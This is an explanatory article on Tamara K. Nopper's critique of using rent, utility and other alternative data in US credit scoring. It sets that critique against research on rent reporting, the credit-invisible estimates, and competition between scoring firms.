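# Tamara K. Nopper on Alternative Data, Fintech and Credit Scoring

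## Credit scores, alternative data and the case for financial inclusion

Tamara K. Nopper is an American sociologist who writes about credit scoring, banking and the racial wealth gap. Nopper has a doctorate from Temple University and is an associate professor at Rhode Island College. The profile page *Tamara K. Nopper*, from the research institute Data & Society, also lists past posts there as a faculty fellow and senior researcher, and a fellowship at Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. Nopper's earlier publications covered Korean immigrant businesses and the banks that financed them, and reports from 2023 and 2024 cover workplace wellness programmes.

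Tens of millions of US adults have no credit score, and lenders usually turn them away. Politicians of both parties, scoring companies and some civil rights groups want to score these people using "alternative data", information that credit files normally leave out, such as rent payments, phone bills or the flow of money through a bank account. They present this as financial inclusion, the policy aim of giving people access to useful and affordable financial services. Nopper doubts that it will achieve this aim. Nopper argues that people who become more visible to a system that already discriminates may simply become easier to penalise, and that the companies that sell scores are the most certain to benefit.

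Nopper makes the argument in five main texts:

- "Digital Character in 'The Scored Society'" (June 2019), a peer-reviewed chapter in *Captivating Technology*, a book that Ruha Benjamin edited for Duke University Press. "Digital character" is Nopper's term for the profile a company builds from online data to infer a person's reliability and morality.
- *Alternative Data and the Future of Credit Scoring* (2020), an August 2020 research report for Data for Progress, which includes a survey of likely voters.
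- *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, a statement that the US House Committee on Financial Services invited in connection with a hearing of October 2021. Its web page bears the date February 2020, which cannot be right. The online library of the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies, a research network at New York University, gives February 2022.
- *Alternative Data, Credit Scoring, and Financial Freedom*, an undated talk at Data & Society.
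- *The Corporations Grading Your Every Financial Move with Tamara K. Nopper*, a long interview with the organiser Maurice Weeks for the podcast *Indebted*.

The same library files three 2019 magazine articles under Nopper's name that other people wrote. Rose Eveleth wrote the Vice column, *Credit Scores Could Soon Get Even Creepier and More Biased*, which quotes an interview Nopper gave for a Slate article, also by Eveleth. Steven Melendez wrote the Fast Company article, according to *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring* (2019), a staff memo from the House Committee on Financial Services.

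### How a score is made and used

Lenders send records of loans and credit cards to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, private companies known in the United States as credit bureaus, and each bureau keeps a credit report on each borrower. A scoring company studies the old reports of many borrowers, checks who later fell behind, and fits an equation that weights each feature of a report by how well it predicted missed payments. The equation then turns a new loan applicant's report into a score that represents the risk of default or serious delinquency, usually over the next one or two years. The features include payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history and the number of new accounts.

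Credit managers used to assess applicants by interview. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) describes them observing how applicants behaved and dressed. She dates the first points-based systems to the 1930s, at retailers such as the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel. FICO, the dominant score today, dates from 1989. Its maker cites market research that found US lenders use FICO scores in more than 90 percent of lending decisions. The main rival is VantageScore, which the three major credit bureaus set up together in 2006.

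A lender can use the score to decide whether to accept an applicant and how much to charge. Weeks gives the example of a car buyer who might borrow at about 3.5 percent with a score of 720 and at 12 percent or more with a score of 620. On a five-year, $20,000 loan, those rates mean monthly payments of roughly $364 and $445, a difference of about $4,900 over the life of the loan. Kelly Thompson Cochran of FinRegLab, a research group that tests new lending data, cites larger gaps in *The Next Frontier*. Borrowers near the usual minimum for approval may pay $7,500 more on a $20,000 car loan than people with high scores, and $86,000 more on a $250,000 mortgage. Insurers, employers and landlords also consult credit reports and scores, so a low score can hurt even people who never want a loan.

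Credit reports leave out a lot because reporting to the bureaus is voluntary and most of the information comes from certain kinds of lender. Someone who has paid rent on time for twenty years and never borrowed may not appear in the bureaus' records at all. Reports also contain no direct information on income or savings.

### What counts as alternative data

Nopper uses definitions from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending. The CFPB's *Request for Information Regarding Use of Alternative Data and Modeling Techniques* (2017) defines traditional data as the information in credit bureaus' core files (loans and credit limits, repayment histories, lenders' inquiries, and public records such as bankruptcies and tax liens) and the information applicants customarily put on a loan form, such as income or length of time at an address. Alternative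 data is everything else. The CFPB conceded that the two may be hard to distinguish. The distinction depends on custom, so rent payments would presumably stop being alternative data once every bureau routinely held them.

Because alternative data covers such different things, Chi Chi Wu, an attorney who gave the National Consumer Law Center's testimony to a House task force in July 2019, separated financial from non-financial data. Nopper uses this distinction, and the Kansas City Fed's *Give Me Some Credit* makes the same one. Financial data includes payments for rent, utilities, phones and insurance, along with bank balances and how regularly money comes in and goes out. Non-financial data includes schools attended, jobs held, how often a person changes address or phone number, browsing and shopping habits, and social media connections.

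The two kinds of data need different justifications. Paying rent every month is much like repaying a loan, so it is easy to see why one might predict the other. A link between applicants' friends and their car payments is much harder to explain to them, even where a correlation exists. Cochran reports that US model builders have been reluctant to use phone and computer habits in lending decisions, partly for fear of disadvantaging communities of colour. Douglas Merrill, then chief executive of the scoring firm ZestFinance, told Eveleth that social media data "doesn't work in credit, and it's just plain creepy". Still, by 2017 the online lender Upstart was using non-financial data such as applicants' education and employment histories to help decide on loans and prices.

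### The argument for inclusion

The case for financial inclusion begins with applicants who have no credit score. According to the Political & Economic Research Council, a think tank that Nopper quotes, "no score equals high risk", and lenders almost always reject such people. Cochran's explanation is that gathering and checking an applicant's finances by hand takes time, so a lender may refuse someone who is a good risk because finding that out costs too much. Rejection then makes it hard to get a score, since the usual way to get one is to have credit already. Some applicants turn to high-cost loans, which, the CFPB noted, may do nothing to build a credit history.

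Bill payments seem to offer a way out of this circle. The CFPB's *Using alternative data to evaluate creditworthiness* explains that a person with no loans on file may still pay other bills regularly, and that this record might persuade some lenders that the person will repay a debt. Advocates can also argue that present credit files are unfair. Cochran cites an estimate that only about 5 percent of files contain any rent, utility or phone data, and much of that data concerns severe delinquencies. A credit report may therefore show that one tenant fell far behind on rent but omit the payments of a neighbour who was always on time. Tim Scott, a Republican senator, said at a Senate hearing that ten years of punctual payments to a utility or phone company "ought to count" when a family wants a home of its own.

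Bank account data supports a different argument, which applies to people who already have scores. Suppose that of every 100 applicants in a low score band, 80 would repay and 20 would not. A lender who sees only the score must refuse all 100 or charge all of them enough to cover the losses on the 20. If bank records show who has steady pay and keeps some money in reserve, the lender can identify many of the 80 and offer them a better price. On this view, people with low scores have the most to gain from finer sorting. By Cochran's figures, about 80 million people had scores below the "prime" level before the pandemic. In national samples from the early 2000s, about two-thirds of African American consumers were in the lowest three-tenths of scores, compared with about a quarter of white consumers.

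FinRegLab found evidence for this in 2019, when it analysed data from six companies that were already lending on the basis of cash flow, meaning the movements in and out of a customer's account. Cash-flow data predicted default where no ordinary credit report was available, and it improved predictions for borrowers who had reports and scores. Its predictive power also appeared fairly consistent across borrowers who probably belonged to different demographic groups. The result is respectable, but it concerns bank records at six firms and does not carry over to rent reporting, which later trials tested directly, let alone to social media.

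Nopper documents support for the idea in both parties. While campaigning for president in 2019, Kamala Harris proposed amending the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law on credit reports, to require that scores include rent, phone and utility payments. She offered this as a remedy for the racial gap in home ownership. Keith Ellison, a Democratic congressman, had introduced the Credit Access and Inclusion Act of 2017 to promote the reporting of such payments, and the House passed it in June 2018. Scott sponsored a Senate bill of the same name. He and Mark Warner, a Democrat, also proposed a bill requiring Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, to consider scores other than the old FICO model they relied on. The NAACP, the National Fair Housing Alliance, estate agents and lenders backed this bill.

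VantageScore, which had an obvious commercial interest, backed it too. Its chief executive, Barrett Burns, promised that competition would "improve fairness, transparency, and inclusiveness", and the company advertised its model with the words "Millions more scored". Regulators were more guarded but broadly favourable. The Federal Reserve (2019) and four other federal agencies said jointly that alternative data may help firms evaluate people who cannot currently get mainstream credit. Even Wu, who went on to warn of the risks, told the House task force that alternative data "has the potential to benefit millions of consumers".

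The CFPB noted in 2017 that sorting borrowers more accurately by risk lowers the price of credit for people who turn out to be good risks, but can raise it for people who turn out to be bad ones. We need evidence, beyond the argument for inclusion, to know how many people fall into each group.

### How many people have no score

Both sides of the debate over alternative data used the same figures for a decade. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that in 2010 some 26 million adults were "credit invisible", with no record at a nationwide bureau, and another 19 million were unscored, with a record too thin or too old to produce a score. Nopper repeats these numbers in the 2020 report, the House statement and the podcast interview. Advocates relied on them more heavily. According to the House Committee on Financial Services memo, alternative data could expand access to credit for more than 40 million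 people, which comes close to assuming that a score would help everyone who lacks one.

In June 2025 the CFPB researchers Michelle Kambara and Cooper Luce corrected these figures in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (2025). The table compares the old estimate with the new ones. The totals and the last row are calculated from the CFPB's numbers.

| US adults | 2010, as published in 2015 | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
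|---|---|---|---|
| Credit invisible (no record) | 25.9 million (11.0%) | 13.5 million (5.8%) | 7.0 million (2.7%) |
| Unscored (record but no score) | about 19 million (8.3%) | 29.7 million (12.7%) | 25.3 million (9.8%) |
| Total without a score | about 45 million | 43.2 million | 32.3 million |
| Share of that total with a record | 43% | 69% | 78% |

The 2010 total changes little, from about 45 million to 43 million, but the proportions within it reverse. The data behind the 2015 estimate had left out every record that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such records appeared to have none. The 2015 report had also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by counting files that held only lenders' inquiries as credit records. Correcting that error alone would have raised the invisible share from 11.0 to 12.0 percent, but the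 fuller data lowered it to 5.8 percent.

American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* swapped the earlier and corrected unscored figures for 2010, which made the unscored group appear to grow over the following decade when it had shrunk from 12.7 to 9.8 percent of adults. In response to the correction, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association asked whether credit invisibility was now rare enough to handle case by case. Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network, a non-profit, argued that people with a file but no score had become the more important group.

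Tescher's reading fits the numbers better. By 2020 almost four in five adults without a score already had a file at a bureau, most often one with no recent activity. This changes the inclusion argument somewhat, because the task for most of these people is to add enough recent information to an existing file. Some of the files contain a debt in collection, so the resulting score may not be a good one. The numbers also complicate Nopper's language of visibility, because the bureaus already hold records on most of the people whom alternative data would expose. For them, alternative data would add detail to the file and produce a score.

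The correction does not address racial disparities, which matter most to Nopper. Studies that Cochran cites, including the CFPB's 2015 report, found that certain models could not score nearly 30 percent of African Americans and Hispanics, compared with about 16 percent of whites and Asians. Kambara and Luce leave a breakdown by race to future work, so the corrected data cannot yet show how large that gap was in 2010 or whether Black adults shared in the improvement by 2020.

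## Nopper's case against alternative data

Nopper's objection concerns what happens to people without credit scores once a company scores them, so it does not depend on exactly how many such people there are. Nopper argues that using data about online behaviour revives old judgements of character, that records of everyday bills create new ways to penalise people, and that "inclusion" is partly a sales pitch as scoring companies compete. These claims are independent, so the worry about late utility bills would remain even if lenders stopped using social media data.

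### Digital character

In *Captivating Technology*, Benjamin (2019) collected studies of how techniques from policing and prisons had spread to places such as hospitals, schools and banks. Nopper's chapter, on lending, introduces the idea of digital character, a profile companies use to judge how reliable, moral and hard-working people are and who they associate with. Nopper repeats the idea in the 2020 report. The chapter's title borrows a phrase from the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who argued in *The Scored Society* that neither consumers nor regulators could fully understand, challenge or audit the process behind a credit score.

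Lenders and credit bureaus once judged character openly. Kiviat describes how agents of the first consumer bureaus asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling. Weeks writes that in the late 1960s the Retail Credit Company, an Atlanta firm that later renamed itself Equifax, listed a Princeton professor as a morals risk because she lived with a man outside marriage. Statistical scores gained acceptance partly as a remedy for this. Nopper told Weeks that people had very valid complaints about discrimination by loan officers, and that FICO presented its score as the scientific answer. Eveleth noted that in 2019 the company's website still credited FICO with "removing bias from the lending process".

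Nopper argues that social media data brings back the old judgement. The 2020 report gives three examples, all from a 2013 article by Erika Eichelberger in *Mother Jones*. LendUp, a San Francisco lender, checked how many friends applicants had on Facebook and Twitter and how often they interacted, and took an active social life as a sign of stability. Neo, a Silicon Valley start-up, studied the number and quality of applicants' LinkedIn contacts to estimate how quickly they would find work after a layoff. Moven, in New York, also used social networking sites when assessing loans. Fortune (2015) reported that Affirm scanned profiles too, to see, for instance, whether a customer had contributed to online libraries of software code.

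Some companies used the word "character" themselves. Lenddo first made loans in Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines based on applicants' online profiles. According to Bank Director's *Are There Better Ways to Predict Creditworthiness?*, it was trying to sell scores in the United States by 2016. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Lenddo's website cited the banker J. P. Morgan's view that character matters more than money.

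Race affects this kind of lending largely through applicants' contacts. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz, in *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*, describe lenders whose algorithms considered who an applicant's contacts were. Under a method like Neo's, two equally reliable workers could get different results because one of them knew more managers. Friendships and workplaces in the United States are still racially divided, so a lender who judges people by their contacts will tend to pass on the advantages and disadvantages of their groups. Lauren Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center similarly warned the US Treasury, in a 2015 letter that Eveleth quotes, that pricing loans this way could discriminate against minority borrowers who had the same credit scores as white borrowers.

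Nopper also distrusts the promise that people can control their scores. If online behaviour affects a score, people may believe they can search for the right things, befriend the right people and "make themselves more lendable", as Nopper put it to Eveleth. In the Data & Society talk, Nopper argues that companies such as FICO use this story of personal responsibility to justify collecting more data.

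The weakness of the argument is that lenders may hardly ever have used social media scores on a scale that mattered. In *Don’t let the hype over “social media scores” distract you*, Aaron Rieke, who worked at Upturn, a group that studies technology and inequality, called such scores "pretty much a myth". He pointed out that Facebook had barred outside developers from using its data to decide who gets a loan or at what rate, and that LinkedIn had adopted a similar policy. A network that supplied data for these decisions would risk taking on the legal duties of a credit bureau, and a lender that used the scores could face discrimination claims. Rieke added that social media data contributes very little where ordinary credit data exists.

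FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, had encouraged the story. He told the *Financial Times* that the number of times people wrote "wasted" in their profiles had some value in predicting repayment: "It's not much, but it's more than zero." A FICO spokeswoman then denied that the company used any social media data in its scores. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion gave similar denials for their consumer scores, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Could Your Social Media Footprint Step On Your Credit History?*, a report by NPR's Alina Selyukh. The denials are self-interested, but they fit the remark by ZestFinance's chief executive that such data does not work in credit. They also fit the legal limits described in PYMNTS's *Can Alternative Data Move The Dial For Financial Inclusion?*, which notes that lenders must be able to show applicants the data and correct it, and may not consider race, religion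 or marital status, all of which a Facebook profile can reveal.

Other researchers are less reassured. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Hiller and Jones, 2022) lists social media activity, college grades and the time of day someone applies among the data that alternative credit products use. In a Virginia Tech article, Jones says that some companies feed LinkedIn and Facebook profiles into credit models and offer no appeals process. These statements are about the industry in general, and there is no solid public evidence that any particular US lender now uses social media profiles to approve or price consumer loans. The named cases are about a decade old, and two of the three companies Nopper cites have left the business. Moven closed its consumer accounts in 2020, and in December 2021 the CFPB stopped LendUp from making new loans after accusing it of misleading borrowers.

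A narrower version of the argument still holds. A lender that rewards applicants for their education, as Upstart has done, is also judging what sort of people they are. But Nopper makes it hard to say where the objectionable kind of judgement begins, because in the interview with Weeks, Nopper says that credit scoring is a risk assessment and that any risk assessment rests on an assumption about character. On that view, a lender that relies on a record of punctual loan payments is judging character too. A defender of payment records can accept this and still prefer them to data about Facebook friends, because a borrower can see the records, dispute them and improve them by paying on time.

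### Compulsory visibility and the visibility penalty

Rent and utility records avoid most of these difficulties. In *Knowing the Score*, Rieke regards monthly bill payments as similar to the loan payments that credit files have long contained. Nopper's argument about visibility is therefore more important than her argument about digital character, because it applies to the data with the best case for inclusion.

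In 2019 Nopper told Eveleth that "coming out of the shadows also means becoming more visible and more trackable". In the 2022 statement to Congress, Nopper developed this idea using two terms. "Compulsory visibility" means that people must become more visible to existing institutions to take part in them. The "visibility penalty" is the harm that may follow when those institutions already discriminate.

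Data collection can be "compulsory" even when a programme asks for consent. A tenant can refuse to have rent reported, but if lenders reject applicants without scores, refusing also means giving up the loan. On ordinary credit data, Nopper quotes the think tank Demos, which says that the bureaus collect data on 220 million Americans without their permission and offer no way to opt out.

Nopper's main example is a late utility bill, which the 2020 report takes from a 2014 primer on data and civil rights by Alex Rosenblat and colleagues. A family that is $150 short one month might pay the rent and the car loan but leave a $150 electricity bill unpaid for five weeks, knowing that the company does not cut customers off straight away. If the company does not share its payment records, the delay costs the family a late fee at most, and no lender learns of it.

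Now suppose the company starts sending every customer's payment record to a credit bureau. The family pays as it did before, and the company still leaves the power on, but it reports the bill as more than 30 days late. Federal law lets the bureau keep that entry on file for up to seven years. Paying late used to be a small, informal loan from the electricity company. Now a scoring model counts it against the family, and the next lender may refuse a loan or charge more for it. The family may not find out until it applies for credit.

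Nopper told Weeks that some landlords make similar arrangements with tenants who need an extra month, and warned that a push for reporting could lead companies to treat late payers more strictly. That warning is a guess about how companies would respond, but the mark on the file follows from full-file reporting itself, in which a company sends the bureau late and missed payments as well as on-time ones.

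How much the mark hurts depends on what credit record the family had before. A lender would probably have rejected a family with no score anyway, so a bad score may do little to change its chance of a loan. But Wu, in testimony for the National Consumer Law Center, said that no credit history can sometimes be better than a bad one. Landlords, employers and insurers also look at credit files, and some may prefer an empty file to one with a missed payment. A family with a fair score has more to lose, because it could borrow at a reasonable price before the electricity company began to report.

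Nopper also asks what would happen to people who dispute a charge. A customer who believes a phone company has charged too much may withhold payment until the company corrects the bill. If the company can report the bill as unpaid, the customer has to choose between risking a lower credit score and paying money they may not owe. Credit bureaus must investigate disputed entries and correct or delete those that are wrong. Nopper doubts this protects people well enough, since complaints about credit or consumer reporting already make up most of those the CFPB receives.

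Nopper is concerned about privacy even when the information is accurate. A monthly record of rent, power and phone payments can show which bills a family paid late when it could not pay them all. Richer households rarely have to choose which bills to pay, so they have less to reveal. Nopper suggests that alternative data could therefore hold already disadvantaged people to a higher standard.

Nopper expects the penalty to fall most heavily on Black people, partly for economic reasons. Paying on time depends on wages, steady work and savings, and Black households on average have less of each. Nopper adds that lenders often charge Black borrowers higher interest, which leaves them less money for the next bill. A scoring formula that ignores race would therefore still record more late payments among Black customers.

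Nopper also argues that "anti-Blackness", meaning racism directed specifically at Black people, has long shaped who loses privacy, who gets punished and how. In the interview, Nopper borrows a phrase from the scholar Jared Sexton and calls Black people the "prototypical targets" of the economy, whose treatment becomes a model for how it treats others.

The economic reasoning rests only on familiar facts about income and wealth. The claim about punishment is harder to test. If it means that Black and white borrowers with identical files fare differently, the scoring formula cannot be the cause, because it gives identical files the same score. The difference would have to come from something else, such as which landlords choose to report, which customers a company quietly forgives, or what a lender does with the score. Nopper does not separate these possibilities, and her 2022 statement presents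 most of this argument as questions for Congress to consider.

Other scholars have described a related pattern as "predatory inclusion". Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier (2017) used the term in a study of student debt, for cases where a marginalised group gains access to something that once excluded it, but on conditions that undermine the benefit. Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, in *Race for Profit* (2019), applied it to the federally backed mortgages that Black buyers could get after 1968, often for run-down houses at inflated prices. Cassandra Jones Havard, whom Nopper cites in the 2020 report, similarly argues that lenders once discriminated by refusing loans and can now do so through the products and prices they offer, using credit scores as justification.

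Nopper mentions predatory inclusion to Weeks and notes that scholars disagree about how to use the term. The visibility penalty covers more cases than predatory inclusion, which usually involves a bad product such as an overpriced mortgage. A late payment on file can hurt even someone who never gets a loan. Nopper has since turned to the workplace. The Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies lists a July 2024 report, *Medicalizing Inequity*, on the risks of "financial wellness" for workers, a subject related to credit scoring.

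### Would positive-only reporting remove the penalty?

Positive-only reporting seems to be a simple way to keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Under this system, a landlord or utility reports only on-time payments to the bureau. The electricity company would report nothing for the family's late month, so no new entry would count against the family. This is a good answer to the utility example as Nopper tells it, but Nopper does not examine the option in the 2020 report or the 2022 statement.

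Reporting only on-time payments does not protect everyone, though. Someone may have no score because their file shows an old debt in collection and no recent activity. A year of on-time rent payments may make the file scorable, but the model will then count the old debt as well as the rent. This person can end up with a poor score even though the landlord reported only on-time payments. A new debt can also reach the file if a utility passes an unpaid bill to a collector and the collector reports it.

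Gaps in a payment record can also suggest that someone missed a payment. If a file shows rent payments from January to May and none in June, a lender may suspect that the tenant didn't pay in June. The tenant might have moved, but a company that builds scoring models can check whether gaps predict default and may want to use them if they do.

Leaving out late payments also makes the data less useful. If 85 of 100 tenants always pay on time and 15 sometimes do not, full-file reporting lets a lender tell the two groups apart. With positive-only reporting, all 100 appear to have clean records, apart from any gaps, and a cautious lender may give little weight to any of them. Protecting the 15 in this way can therefore make reporting less helpful to the 85.

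Some legislation that used the word "positive" did not limit reporting to positive information. Scott's Credit Access and Inclusion Act of 2018 was about "positive" credit information, but the passage Nopper quotes covers "a consumer's performance in making payments" on a lease or a utility or phone contract, and performance includes paying late. Nopper does not mention this, although it strengthens the case for caution.

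Fannie Mae's use of rent data avoids several of these problems. Since September 2021, its underwriting software has been able to look for rent payments in an applicant's bank statements, with the applicant's permission. Regular payments can help the application, and missed ones do not count against it. Landlords do not have to report anything, and the rent does not have to appear on a credit file. Nopper's concern about privacy remains, because applicants still have to show a lender their bank records.

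### Inclusion as market competition

Nopper's third argument is about the companies that promote alternative data. She quotes Amy Traub of Demos, who told Congress that consumers are not the credit bureaus' customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Lenders buy the reports and scores. A scoring company can therefore profit from "inclusion" if lenders want the product, whether or not the people it scores are better off.

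VantageScore is Nopper's main example. The three credit bureaus created it to challenge FICO, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept using an old FICO model. Urban Institute's *Adopting Alternative Data in Credit Scoring Would Allow Millions of Consumers* puts their share of new mortgages at 50 to 60 percent in most years, so a score they did not accept had little chance in the wider market. Scott and Warner proposed the Credit Score Competition Act of 2017 to make the two companies consider other scores.

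VantageScore's chief executive praised the bill for promising fairness and inclusiveness, but he first complained about the market: "No single company should have a government-sanctioned monopoly." Nopper concludes that talk of inclusion here may have more to do with competition between companies than with the racial wealth gap.

In 2015 FICO was testing its own alternative-data score, FICO Score XD. It used phone and utility records from Equifax and public records from LexisNexis to score people FICO's ordinary model could not. FICO was therefore buying data from one of the owners of its main rival, VantageScore. The bureaus can gain from additional data whichever score lenders prefer, because both scores depend on the bureaus' files. Wu raised this concern when she warned that giving the bureaus more data "only increases the oligopoly power of these three companies".

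Congress never passed the Credit Score Competition Act as a separate law, but it included much the same requirement in a May 2018 banking law. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, issued a rule in 2019 on how the two companies should assess new scores. In October 2022 the agency approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, both of which can use rent, utility and phone payments that appear in a credit file. It first planned to require both scores for each loan, but in July 2025 its director, William Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the old FICO score.

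A price war followed. In October 2025 FICO offered to license its mortgage scores directly to the firms that assemble credit reports for lenders, which would remove the bureaus' mark-up. Equifax responded by offering VantageScore 4.0 for $4.50, less than half FICO's new standard price of $10.

This sequence supports Nopper's description of the reform as a fight over market share. Eight years after Scott and Warner introduced their bill, the bureaus' score had gained a place in the mortgage market. The benefit to renters was less certain. A model that can use rent payments does not help a tenant whose landlord does not report them, and few credit files contain rent data.

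But borrowers could benefit even if the companies' motives are selfish. Cheaper scores could slightly reduce the cost of applying for a mortgage, and a better model could help some applicants even if its owners cared only about beating FICO. Nopper's 2022 statement allows for this, since it says only that inclusion "may primarily benefit" the companies.

The companies' motive is still a good reason to distrust their own measures of success. VantageScore's slogan, "Millions more scored", is about how many people have scores, not how many have affordable loans. A scoring company can charge a lender the same fee for a score of 520 as for one of 720.

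## Evidence on who gains and who loses

Nopper bases her arguments on laws, company statements, other people's research and, in the 2020 report, a survey of likely voters. She does not measure what happens to borrowers once a landlord or an electricity company starts reporting to a credit bureau. Housing researchers and economists have measured some of these effects, mainly for rent. There is also new evidence on whether credit scores and online lenders assess Black borrowers inaccurately, which is a separate question from whether more data would help them.

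### What rent reporting does to scores

The best evidence on rent reporting comes from a randomised trial that the Urban Institute published in June 2025. The researchers recruited 269 renters from six subsidised properties in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned them to have their rent payments reported to a credit bureau either immediately or four months later (Harati, 2025, *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters*). According to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025), all the tenants had opted in and only on-time payments were reported.

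Reporting raised the share of tenants with a VantageScore by about 12 percentage points. It also produced a large, statistically significant rise in the share scoring at least 601, where the "near-prime" band begins. The researchers found no significant effect on the share reaching 661, the threshold for "prime", but the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect.

Raising a credit score above 600 can save a borrower a lot of money. GlobeSt cites average used-car loan rates of 18.6 percent for people with FICO scores between 501 and 600, and 13.3 percent for those between 601 and 660. But the trial measured VantageScores, and a lender may check a FICO score instead. In *Building Credit with Rent Data*, a study for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Toh (2026) notes that FICO's first model that counts rent came out in 2014. A lender using an older version would see no difference from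 reported rent.

The trial provides little evidence about long-run effects, because after four months both groups were having their rent reported. It also overlapped with pandemic rental assistance, which may have helped more tenants than usual to pay on time. Harati gives no results by race, and the sample of 269 was too small to detect anything but a very large difference between Black tenants and others.

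The tenants were also volunteers. Tenants who expect to pay late have an obvious reason not to sign up, so a trial of volunteers probably tests rent reporting on the people most likely to benefit. Since 2021, California has required many landlords of subsidised housing to offer rent reporting, and staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) interviewed eight of these landlords. Pollock, McRae and Rudd report the results in *Understanding the Implementation of Rent Reporting Programs for Residents of Affordable Housing*. The landlords estimated that only about 4 to 15 percent of tenants had enrolled, and many said that tenants were suspicious of how their data would be used.

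For an earlier HUD study, researchers fed public housing tenants' rent records, including late payments, into two scoring models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0, to see how the scores would change. The records covered more than 9,000 households in Cook County, Louisville and Seattle. According to HUD's *First-of-its-kind study examines reporting rent payments to credit reporting agencies* (2020), the share of tenants without a score fell from 49 to 7 percent in one model and from 11 percent to zero in the other. Many tenants still had subprime scores.

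CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, reports that when the data included both late and on-time payments, scores rose for 23 percent of tenants under one scoring model and 61 percent under the other. The tenants and their rent payments were the same, and only the scoring formula differed. CDIA does not give the number of tenants whose scores fell. HUD's *Potential Impacts of Credit Reporting Public Housing Rental Payment Data* (2020) states in its abstract that reporting "could be detrimental to credit scores for a subset of tenants".

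### A hundred renters

Toh estimated what these effects might be nationwide, using a 2024 Federal Reserve survey in which people rated their own credit scores and said whether they had fallen behind on rent. Toh assumed that renters with low or unknown scores usually have thin files, so new information would change their scores the most. The table shows the results for 100 typical renters.

| Renters out of 100 | If landlords report only on-time rent | If landlords report late rent too |
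|---|---|---|
| 43 with a low score or none, never behind on rent | Large gain | Large gain |
| 17 with a low score or none, behind on rent at some point | A new score or a moderate gain | A smaller gain, or a fall for some |
| About 37 with a high score, never behind on rent | Little change | Little change |
| 3 or 4 with a high score, behind on rent at some point | Little change | Little change, or some decline |

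The choice between positive-only and full-file reporting matters most for the 17. Suppose one of them pays on time for ten months and misses two. Positive-only reporting adds ten good entries to the file. Full-file reporting also adds the two missed payments, which may lower the score a lot because the file contains little else. Payment history accounts for 35 to 40 percent of a score, and Toh notes that missed payments especially hurt people with thin files.

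For this reason it would be a mistake to pool the Urban Institute's results with those for full-file reporting in public housing. The average would not describe any policy that anyone has proposed. A study of positive-only reporting will not measure the harm that worries Nopper, however many people it covers. VantageScore's *New Analysis Finds Millions of Renters Become Mortgage Eligible* (2025) covers more than 600,000 renters but counts only the benefit of on-time payments.

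People who want credit and can't get it have the most to gain and the most to lose. Toh looked separately at renters with "unmet credit needs", such as those who had been turned down by a lender or had used high-cost alternatives. About 48 in 100 of these renters could see large gains. Another 31 had low or no scores and had been behind on rent, so they might gain only a little, or lose if landlords reported everything. Among renters without unmet needs, only 9 in 100 had low or no scores and had been behind on rent.

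These numbers are estimates of potential effects and probably overstate the benefits of rent reporting. Some people with low scores have long credit files with many missed payments, and a year of on-time rent payments would not change those scores much. Toh also points out that many renters in earlier studies remained subprime even under positive-only reporting, probably because they were likely to miss payments.

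### Late bills and the search for a home

None of these studies tests Nopper's own example, a late electricity bill, but *Full File Utility Credit Reporting* (2026), a National Consumer Law Center brief, shows how many people could face that situation. In survey data for 2023 and 2024, 23.7 percent of US households had missed a utility bill or failed to pay one in full during the past year. Among households of colour, the figure was 32.4 percent. Most gas and electricity companies now report only seriously overdue accounts to the credit bureaus.

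According to the brief, about 17 percent of Peoples Gas customers in Chicago were more than 30 days late in January 2026, compared with 26 percent in mostly non-white zip codes. Late payment was more closely correlated with race than with household income. This supports Nopper's prediction about who would be penalised, although the figures describe neighbourhoods and don't show how far anyone's score would fall.

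NCLC says that a single payment 30 days late can cut a FICO score by as much as 60 to 110 points. The pilot studies of rent reporting listed in NCLC's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2024) found gains of 10 to 23 points, or 60 in one case. The comparison is rough because high scores have further to fall, but one late payment could clearly undo the benefit of many months of on-time payments.

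The 2024 brief deals more with housing than with loans. Many landlords reject any applicant with a late rent payment on file, so a family that has to move because of a rent increase may be unable to find another home. A lawyer who volunteered at a homeless shelter told NCLC that at least six of about ten people seen there had enough income to rent but couldn't because of a rent-related credit record. One lawyer's clients are too few to show how common this is, but their cases show that the harm can be much worse than an expensive loan. Studies that track only credit scores would not measure that harm.

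Black renters would be especially exposed to harm from rent reporting. NCLC cites an Urban Institute finding that 45 percent of them missed or were late with at least one rent payment in the year from July 2020, which was an unusually bad period. It also describes a Harlem landlord who used credit reporting against tenants withholding rent over rats and broken heating, a case similar to Nopper's worry about people who dispute a phone bill.

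NCLC would rather have mortgage lenders look for rent payments in bank account records, as Fannie Mae already does. Tenants pay no monthly fee for this, and a lender who sees no rent payment may assume that the tenant paid in cash. These are good reasons to prefer bank data, but they do not show how many more people would get a loan.

### Do credit scores misjudge Black borrowers?

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They found a median credit score of 604 for Black people and 743 for white people, so most Black people with a score fell below the level needed for a conventional mortgage.

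A gap of 139 points could be unfair in two ways. The score might overstate Black borrowers' risk of default. Or it might predict default correctly, but the higher risk results from unequal conditions such as lower wages or less help from family. Better prediction could fix the first problem but not the second.

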